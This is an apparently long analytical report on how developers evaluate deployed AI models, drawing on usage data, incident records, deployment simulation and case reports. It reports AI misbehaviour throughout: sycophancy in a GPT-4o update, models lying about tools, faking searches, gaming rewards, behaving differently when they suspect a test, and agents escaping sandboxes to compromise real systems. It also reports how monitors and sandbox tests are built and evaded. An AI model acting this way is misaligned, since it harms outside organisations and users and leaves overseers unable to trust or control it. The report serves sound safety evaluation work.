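An August 2026 update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) renames the tool Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR use it to study roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote their own questions but saw only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in over half of the conversations, though earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. People brought consequential work to Claude most often when seeking professional guidance, particularly on law and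 money, which is a good reason to test those subjects more.

METR's part of the pilot is one of the few attempts to measure an opportunity from usage data. Its early results suggest that newer models save users more time. However, these results rely on Claude's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI. METR found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

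### User reports and incident databases

*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system for collecting conversations and ratings from users. The model failed in some way in 45 of 194 conversations. Users gave those an average satisfaction rating of 3.02, compared with 4.54 for the rest, so ratings help to identify failures. But they may not help equally with all kinds. Conversations in which the model misunderstood the request averaged 2.80, while those with factual errors averaged 3.57. Only seven conversations had factual errors, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible because people notice immediately when a model misunderstands them and may never learn that a fact was wrong. A developer who chose tests by counting complaints would probably test too little for factual errors.

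Incident databases have a similar problem on a larger scale. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also listed 5,312 hazards. The OECD's monitor processes news in four-day windows, so an incident that journalists return to months later can appear several times. Most harms never reach the news. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that public databases mostly hold high-level facts, while developers can collect much fuller records of their own systems. The EU AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents, which could narrow that gap.

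The totals also depend heavily on who reports incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 6,297 incidents from databases of software vulnerabilities and only 342 from a database of harms to people. An evaluator who divided a budget in proportion to these counts would spend 95% of it on software security, mainly because security researchers routinely publish what they find.

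Incident records are more useful for finding gaps in tests than for estimating risk. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents. In 92 of them nobody attacked the system, and 87 of those events caused real harm. In one of the 92, a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The researchers found that all 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark were prompt injections by an attacker. The benchmark therefore does not test whether agents cause harm when nobody attacks them.

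An evaluator can act on a gap like that without a failure rate. The registry can't provide one, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Its statistics also depend on a few prolific publishers. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% when Kumar and colleagues leave out the ten largest sources. Their employer sells security products for agents, which may have influenced which incidents they collected.

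*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) describes how to turn the failures of a financial institution's digital receptionist into new tests. Staff review and fix each failure, then keep it as a test to repeat after later changes. The pilot found faults that were not visible in the receptionist's high average scores, but it did not measure whether the process made the receptionist better.

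### Replaying conversations through an unreleased model

Deployment simulation uses past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out OpenAI's procedure:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
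2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Measure how often each known kind occurs, using a fixed set of instructions for an AI grader. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

For example, suppose a user asked an older model to summarise a report, then asked where one figure came from. The new model receives the whole exchange, ending with that question, and writes its own answer. If it invents a source, the grader records a failure.

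The study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed identifying details and used conversations only from people who allow their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers' conversations, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex and from outside software that calls the models directly.

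OpenAI tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content or conversations, such as hate, help with violent crime, and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine include cases where the model lies about tools, invents facts, claims to have finished work it hasn't, or writes in its reasoning that it is being tested.

OpenAI registered two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It filed the first on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed the second on 20 April, after the release. The main results use the second set. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

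### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI compared the simulation with two baselines. The first, Challenging Prompts, is a set of tests that OpenAI already used for release decisions. The tests were made from real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The second baseline assumes that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one.

The headline result covers 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The cases come from only seven kinds of content across three releases.

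Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were on extremism, where its tests recorded no failures for any model and so could not indicate a direction of change. This is a weakness of a saturated test, and the simulation did better because it could still detect changes. But without extremism, the simulation's lead is much smaller, at 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. When small changes are also included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

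The simulation did less well at predicting the exact rates for GPT-5.4. It beat Challenging Prompts on six of nine behaviours. It beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's on 11 of 20, but did slightly worse than that assumption on average by the scoring method the team had registered.

Williams and colleagues reply that the behaviours that change most are the ones that matter, and that the simulation was closer than assuming no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only behaviours for which assuming no change was wrong by at least that much, and developers can't identify those before release. The reply's point about what matters is still fair, because a developer who always assumes no change will never get a warning. A method that has similar average accuracy and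 sometimes gives a warning is therefore worth having.

A few of the forecasts show how mixed the results were. The rates are per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

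The first forecast was accurate and would have warned OpenAI that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, in time to run more tests on tool use. The last was off by a factor of 21 and in the wrong direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would therefore be about 15 or 7.

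To find the cause of the large errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, but the largest errors remained, so the main problem was the simulated environment rather than a change in what users asked. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the cause was a difference between its software for generating responses and the software that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this difference. Forecasts for later models are needed to test whether the fix was enough.

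### Finding calculator hacking

The only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in these conversations was calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Developers writing tests by hand would probably not have thought to test for this.

Williams and colleagues report that an automated audit of the simulation would have found the behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. This is one encouraging case, but they ran the check when OpenAI already knew about the behaviour, which was fairly common. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the audit would find something rarer. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. The team could rule out new behaviours that occur in more than roughly 3 in 100,000 responses only by assuming that the audit never misses one that appears at least ten times.

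Calculator hacking also shows that a developer can find a fault without being able to forecast its rate accurately. Once OpenAI had found the fault, it could add a grader for it and track it in every later model, but the simulation still badly underestimated how common it would be in GPT-5.4. A developer can reasonably use a replay to add tests, but should be more careful about dropping a test because the forecast rate is low.

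### Evaluation awareness

Replaying real conversations also helps address evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, and it could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

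| Source of the conversation | Separate copy called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

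The simulation is close to real use on all three measures, while ordinary tests differ greatly from real use on the first. The near-perfect scores in that column are less alarming than they look, because the separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and a model can identify a mathematics problem as a test and still have no reason to answer it differently. The other columns matter more because they record what the model thought about without prompting from the researchers.

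The averages also hide large differences between tests. About 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming samples came from a single test, about sabotaging safety evaluations, where the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test 44% of the time. In eight of the other 14 scheming tests, the reasoning never mentioned one. A developer should therefore look at each test separately and start by rewriting the ones that models recognise most often.

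All of this relies on models writing down what they notice. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts and treats monitoring after release as a separate source of evidence. That seems wise, because ordinary conversations are easy to make realistic, but a test in which a model could, say, disable its own monitoring is unusual enough to arouse suspicion however carefully someone builds it.

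### What outside evaluators can do with public chats

Outside evaluators usually can't access a company's conversations with users. WildChat is a public substitute containing a million conversations from people who used ChatGPT models for free between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to share them. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through its newer models and compared the results with real use.

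Estimates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses, an average-sized error would give an estimate of about 24 or 4 with WildChat, and about 18 or 6 with the private data. Using WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less gave the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are decent given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old.

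In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the replayed WildChat conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to real use. An outsider with early access could therefore have found it. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader made the results only somewhat worse on average. For misalignment, the average error rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The results worsened much more for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model really thought.

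WildChat works worst for agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few involved tools. For six behaviours related to agentic work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6 times for all misalignment, which includes those six, so they presumably averaged the errors differently for each figure. The safest reading is that errors were much larger for the six agentic behaviours.

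Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, which tests for serious misbehaviour such as deception and resisting oversight. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest this may be because common faults, such as making things up, determine much of a model's score on both, so the agreement doesn't necessarily mean that everyday chats can replace Petri.

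An outside evaluator can use WildChat as a screening test to decide which models and faults to examine more closely, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe. OpenAI has checked it only against its own models, whose predecessors produced the original chats, and other companies' users may differ more from WildChat's. In the Anthropic Insights pilot, some research questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's more casual and creative uses. Companies could help by checking public datasets against their own data and publishing the errors.

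### What a clean sample proves

Whatever the source of the conversations, an evaluator needs to know how much to conclude from finding no failures. Suppose a failure occurs independently in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
>
> *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
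>
> *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

By the rule of three, an evaluator would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure if its true rate were higher than 3/*n*.

| Conversations without a failure | 95% upper bound | As a frequency |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 in 333 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1,300,000 | 0.00023% | 1 in 433,000 |

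A model could still cause a lot of harm even if 1.3 million conversations contain no failures. Those conversations would give an upper bound of about 1 failure in 433,000, and at that rate a billion later conversations would include about 2,300 failures. OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations also involved four models. For GPT-5.4 alone, 700,000 conversations without a failure would give an upper bound of about 1 in 233,000.

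The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure and that the conversations are independent. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If ten people each had 100 similar conversations, the 1,000 conversations may provide little more evidence than ten independent ones, and the bound could be as high as 26%.

The rule applies to a failure that the evaluator is looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure that no one has seen yet. The classic estimate, by Good and Turing, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. A tester who keeps finding kinds that appear only once has probably not found them all. If 1,000 sessions include 20 such kinds, the chance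 that the next session brings a new one is about 2%.

That estimate is for a sample size chosen in advance. Developers tend to check results as they go and stop when the results look good, which makes an ordinary 95% bound too optimistic. Li and colleagues designed a bound that stays valid however often it is checked, so developers can use it to decide when to stop testing. They tried it on a public collection of about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, sorting the failures into 538 kinds. To be 95% confident that the chance of a new kind was below 10%, they needed 3,045 sessions on average. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, since at most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure. When they used an AI grader and had a more reliable grader spot-check it, they needed only 896 labels from the more reliable grader but 8,943 sessions.

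### Rare misuse, new products and long agent tasks

Rare, severe misuse is hard to study in typical traffic because so little of it appears there. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1.3 million has only a 12% chance of including one. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. People planning serious harm may also split their requests between several models, or use the services and privacy settings that the study left out.

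Evaluators can improve the odds of finding rare failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily. Suppose a failure occurs only in the 0.1% of conversations that concern dangerous chemicals. If evaluators tested 100,000 of those and found no failures, they could put an upper bound of about 3 in 100 million on the overall failure rate. Random sampling would take 100 million conversations to reach the same bound. But evaluators have to know where the failures occur, and they would need to search about 100 million conversations to collect the sample. For the most severe risks, it makes more sense to write the dangerous requests directly, as red-teamers do. Replaying past conversations could still save effort by replacing some of the hand-written tests for common faults.

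A new product may have no relevant traffic at all. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Earlier conversations could not have shown how people would use this feature. Anthropic tested it before launch, then ran Clio on conversations that used it after launch and adjusted its safety measures. The method from Li and colleagues can correct for differences between test tasks and real ones, but only when the evaluator knows how much more or less common each task will be in real use than in the test, which nobody knows for a new product. A limited release can provide the first data, though early users are often more skilled and more forgiving than later ones.

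Long agent tasks are difficult to replay because the agent acts on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files. An unreleased model that repeated these calls on live systems could cause the damage that the evaluator wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another AI model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then tested whether a third model could tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

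This is impressive, and OpenAI later used simulated coding tasks to test Astra. But a realistic run does not guarantee an accurate forecast. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks through GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. The team also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but the study does not compare them with what GPT-5.5 went on to do. The original conversation also helps the simulator less when the new model takes different steps from the old one, as a much more capable agent is likely to do often. Developers therefore still need to test whole tasks in a closed environment, especially tasks the previous model could not finish.

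## Case reports: results and incidents that changed what was tested

Developers can use replays to look for faults before release, but many tests are added after something goes wrong. The developer then publishes an account of what its tests missed and what it will test from then on. These accounts are the most direct evidence that results change test plans. They are also a selected sample, because companies decide which failures to write up, and a failure that outsiders have noticed is harder to keep quiet about. None of the companies below kept its old test plan running alongside the new one to see which caught more, so there is no comparison group.

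### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early use for two days, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

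Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, and an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The automated results were good and users in the A/B test liked the update, but some of the experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model thought it felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had people researching emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

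The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI's A/B tests also use as one of their measures. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not it has become more useful. This is the same overlap between development and assurance evaluations, but with ratings instead of benchmark questions. OpenAI had also tested many of the changes individually. Each looked beneficial, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

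OpenAI saw a choice between launching the update and withholding it because of a few testers' impressions, and it launched. It could also have delayed the launch for a few days and built a proper test for the testers' complaint. That test would have been very valuable because its result could have changed the decision.

The case complicates the advice that small, reversible changes need only light testing. The update looked small, and because OpenAI could withdraw it, the harm lasted only a few days. But OpenAI had no test that would have shown how much the model's behaviour had changed, and it later concluded that no launch is "small".

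OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to staff who try the model by hand. It published these plans a week after the update, too early to have measured any benefit. Giving more weight to hands-on testers, if OpenAI keeps that promise, is probably more valuable than testing for sycophancy, a fault the company already knows about, because a tester's unease may be the first sign of a fault that has no test yet.

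### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had left their closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to check its own logs (Willison, 2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had got into outside organisations' real systems. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Nobody had noticed it for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

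Anthropic had run cyber tests since February 2025, starting with 40 exercises from the Cybench benchmark and adding more as models improved. In these capability evaluations, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and, as usual in such tests, ran without cyber safeguards. In all four incidents, a configuration error left the environment connected to the internet, although according to the prompt the model had no connection. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed.

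Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic judged the models more harshly, concluding that they had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless, meaning willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Evaluators need to check settings if a wrong setting was the only fault, but they need new tests of the models if the models were also at fault.

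Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier reports, but nothing in its pre-release audits suggested they could be this severe. It had never run a cyber exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

Running the existing tests more times would have been a poor way to find the problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so another 1,000 runs of the same mix would have had about a 4% chance of including one. But when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The behaviour was rare in the logs mainly because the situation was rare. Nobody had thought of that situation before it happened, but a test that recreated it could have exposed the behaviour in a handful of runs.

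Anthropic has since added such scenarios to its pre-release testing. One is a broken exercise that can only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and another is based on part of the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic also replayed the incidents to test its monitors. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, while a set of offline monitors caught all but the Mythos 5 incident. Replayed incidents are planted cases of the kind discussed earlier, and they give a direct but very small sample of how often a safeguard fails.

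The test environments also had to be tested. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", because it had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after the fact. It now asks every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is closed, and to have the model try to get out under close supervision. The organisation must also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. Prompts must tell the model what it is not allowed to do, and a live monitor must be able to end the run.

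The rule about solvable exercises applies to capability evaluations, where an impossible task is a waste. It doesn't conflict with the new scenarios that have no permitted solution, because those measure propensity, and an impossible task creates the temptation that the evaluator wants to study.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped running higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. During the pause, it presumably learned less about what its next models could do.

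OpenAI's response included the closer attention to internal use and the proposed safety cases for training runs described earlier. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, adds that OpenAI published work in October on testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable the monitoring. Both companies had therefore begun to use incidents to test their safeguards as well as their models.

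There is some evidence of improvement since then. In the recreated incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. However, this compares different models with different training. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do in a real one. The problem also still occurred in external testing, where a partner saw Mythos 5.1 leave its environment to read files, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. METR agreed to investigate the four earlier incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from other periods.

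### Problems caught before release

The model loop worked much as it should in one case that did not begin with outside harm. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task. It then changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier snapshot.

By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks, and returned them to use only after fixing them. In some cases, automated monitors had flagged a flawed environment and human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm, the same mistake OpenAI made when it dismissed its testers' unease.

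One experiment gives some reason to think such checks are worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the resulting model was willing to attack outside systems and tamper with its own reward. The model misbehaved less before this training. Because the two versions differed only in that training, this is stronger causal evidence than anything else in these cases. But all 80 environments were flawed, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a few flawed environments do among many good ones. Anthropic suspects that its checks prevented worse incidents and that gaps in them contributed to the ones that happened, but both claims are hard to test.

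OpenAI acted on a propensity evaluation at a later stage with GPT-6.1 Astra, when the model was already scheduled for release. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

The benefit of shelving a model is almost impossible to measure, because nobody sees the harm it would have done. The public record will therefore contain fewer successes of this kind than failures, and a reader who counted cases would underestimate how often evaluations work. If OpenAI uses the same scope tests to guide the further training, it will need new ones for the next release decision.

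### Siren

Siren is Anthropic's clearest attempt to turn the summer's incidents into a standing test. Anthropic announced it on 24 November, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). It measures whether an agent will leave its sandbox, the closed environment it works in, when it can. An agent that leaves reaches only a second sandbox with no connection to real systems.

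Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes the design. The researchers built 26 sandboxes from five common tools and gave each an easily found weakness, so that the result would depend on the model's choice and hardly at all on its skill. The agent received a routine maintenance job, which was sometimes impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. Something useful, such as a login, lay outside. The agent might get messages urging it to hurry or look everywhere, but none gave it permission to leave. The researchers ran six models through more than 1,700 scenarios without the protections Anthropic puts on its products.

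The four newest models looked outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found. A similar test at the release of Mythos 5.2 two weeks earlier, which Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes without the name Siren, gave higher rates for the same models:

| Model | Used outside material, release test | Misused outside material, Siren |
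|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The last three Siren entries give the range for all four of the newest models. The two tests probably differed in their scenarios and in what counted as misuse. Both tests clearly separate the newest models from the older ones, but the rates depend a good deal on the set-up. A rule such as "release only below 2%" could therefore pass a model on one test and fail it on the other.

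Why the rates fell is less clear. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic had added training to stop models from breaking rules when they work alone, and that one of the researchers thinks this could be a main reason. The newest models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, doing so in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The researchers don't know how much of the caution comes from suspecting a test.

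Anthropic could investigate this with a method it used on Claude Opus 4.6. When it suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. If Siren's misuse rates stayed low under the same treatment, the training explanation would look much stronger.

Siren also measures the effect of several remedies by testing the same models with and without them. A description of the sandbox and six rules reduced escapes by 68% to 96%. A tool for reporting weaknesses reduced them by 7 to 33 percentage points. A filter that checks each command blocked the first harmful one in 96% to 100% of replayed cases, but the researchers had tuned the filter on those same cases, so that figure is probably too high.

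With the rules, the reporting tools and the filter all in place, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each model faced 1,700 independent scenarios, the rule of three would put the true rate for those five below about 0.2% in such scenarios. But the scenarios share 26 sandboxes, and if a model behaves the same way throughout a sandbox, the bound could be as high as 11%. The remedies also lowered two models' completion rates by about nine percentage points on tasks that they could have finished without leaving.

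Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* reports that Siren has been one of Anthropic's evaluations since Claude Haiku 5.5. If Siren had existed in the spring, Mythos 5's result of 25.8% would have been a strong warning. However, the researchers designed Siren after they knew what had gone wrong, so this is not an independent success. A fairer test would be whether Siren warns of an incident that nobody had in mind when designing it.

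### When a test no longer rules out a risk

All of these cases end in a fairly definite finding, but developers increasingly have to report inconclusive results in their system cards, the reports they publish with their models. Once models pass the tests that used to rule out a risk, as with the saturated biology benchmarks, the developer must either find a harder test or argue from other evidence.

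Harder tests help for a while, but in AI research they have been running out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes new, more difficult assessments of its safeguards. A thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong pointed out that every test of AI research in one system card was close to saturation. The heaviest users among the staff reported a median speed-up of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times. The thread's author suspected that those figures were inflated but noted that there was very little evidence in the card to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

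Staff surveys are a weak substitute for a test. In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as negative. METR wanted a larger sample, more finely graded answers and other kinds of evidence. It also objected that Anthropic had focused on full automation of research and overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up well before then.

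In the system card for Mythos 5.2, much of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his review on the blog thezvi, Anthropic weighed mixed evidence on biological risk. Expert teams had 16 hours to attempt demanding tasks with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in time without it. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold.

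Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have changed it. Without such a number, the company can describe every result as a modest step up from the last one. He sees the same danger in Anthropic's argument about misalignment, which lists what has changed since the previous model. Ten releases that each improve an ability by 10% multiply it by 2.6, though no single step looks alarming. Comparing each new model with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor would show the total change.

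Relying on judgement can still be justified, because nobody knows which score on a feasibility scale corresponds to real danger. A number chosen for appearance's sake could force a needless restriction or give false comfort. Mowshowitz admits he doesn't know where the thresholds should be, and thinks Anthropic's process mostly produces good decisions. But a company could write down before a test which result would lead it to act, and explain any later change. This would leave room for judgement while making it possible to check.

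Mowshowitz thinks the judgement went wrong on AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and the company said it did not believe internal use of Mythos 5.2 had that effect. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of a factor of 1.88, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the data came out at 2 or more. METR had just estimated a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, for a later internal model. In an earlier note, METR had argued that the boost to Anthropic's researchers was plausibly above 2, although faster researchers need not speed up overall progress by the same factor, since progress also depends on computing power.

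If the 32 refits are treated as a rough one-in-three probability that the threshold has been crossed, the disagreement is partly about how high that probability must be to justify acting. If acting too early does much less harm than acting too late, one in three is ample reason to act. A company that asks only whether it believes the threshold has been crossed is in effect waiting for the probability to pass 50%.

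According to Mowshowitz, the day after the release Anthropic updated its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. The policy applies when the company observes or expects the acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. The same filing warned that Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, which is a reason to set the warning threshold below the level of concern.

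Outside testers don't always have time to test broadly. UK AISI had an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 for three working days, which left time for little more than a few narrow tests. Mowshowitz thought releasing the model was correct, but wrote that the process behind the decision was "breaking down".

### Anthropic's advice on building safety tests

Kumari summarises the recommendations for safety evaluations that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026. The first is to begin with a clearly defined question about the behaviour being tested. OpenAI's release process for GPT-4o would have failed at this step because it included no test for sycophancy.

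Anthropic also wants developers to test for both harmful help and needless refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide may score well on a refusal test, but someone in distress needs sympathy and guidance towards human support. Specialists such as psychologists or biologists should help decide what counts as a good answer. Tests in cybersecurity and other high-risk areas should run in restricted environments with live monitoring, a recommendation that clearly draws on what happened in July.

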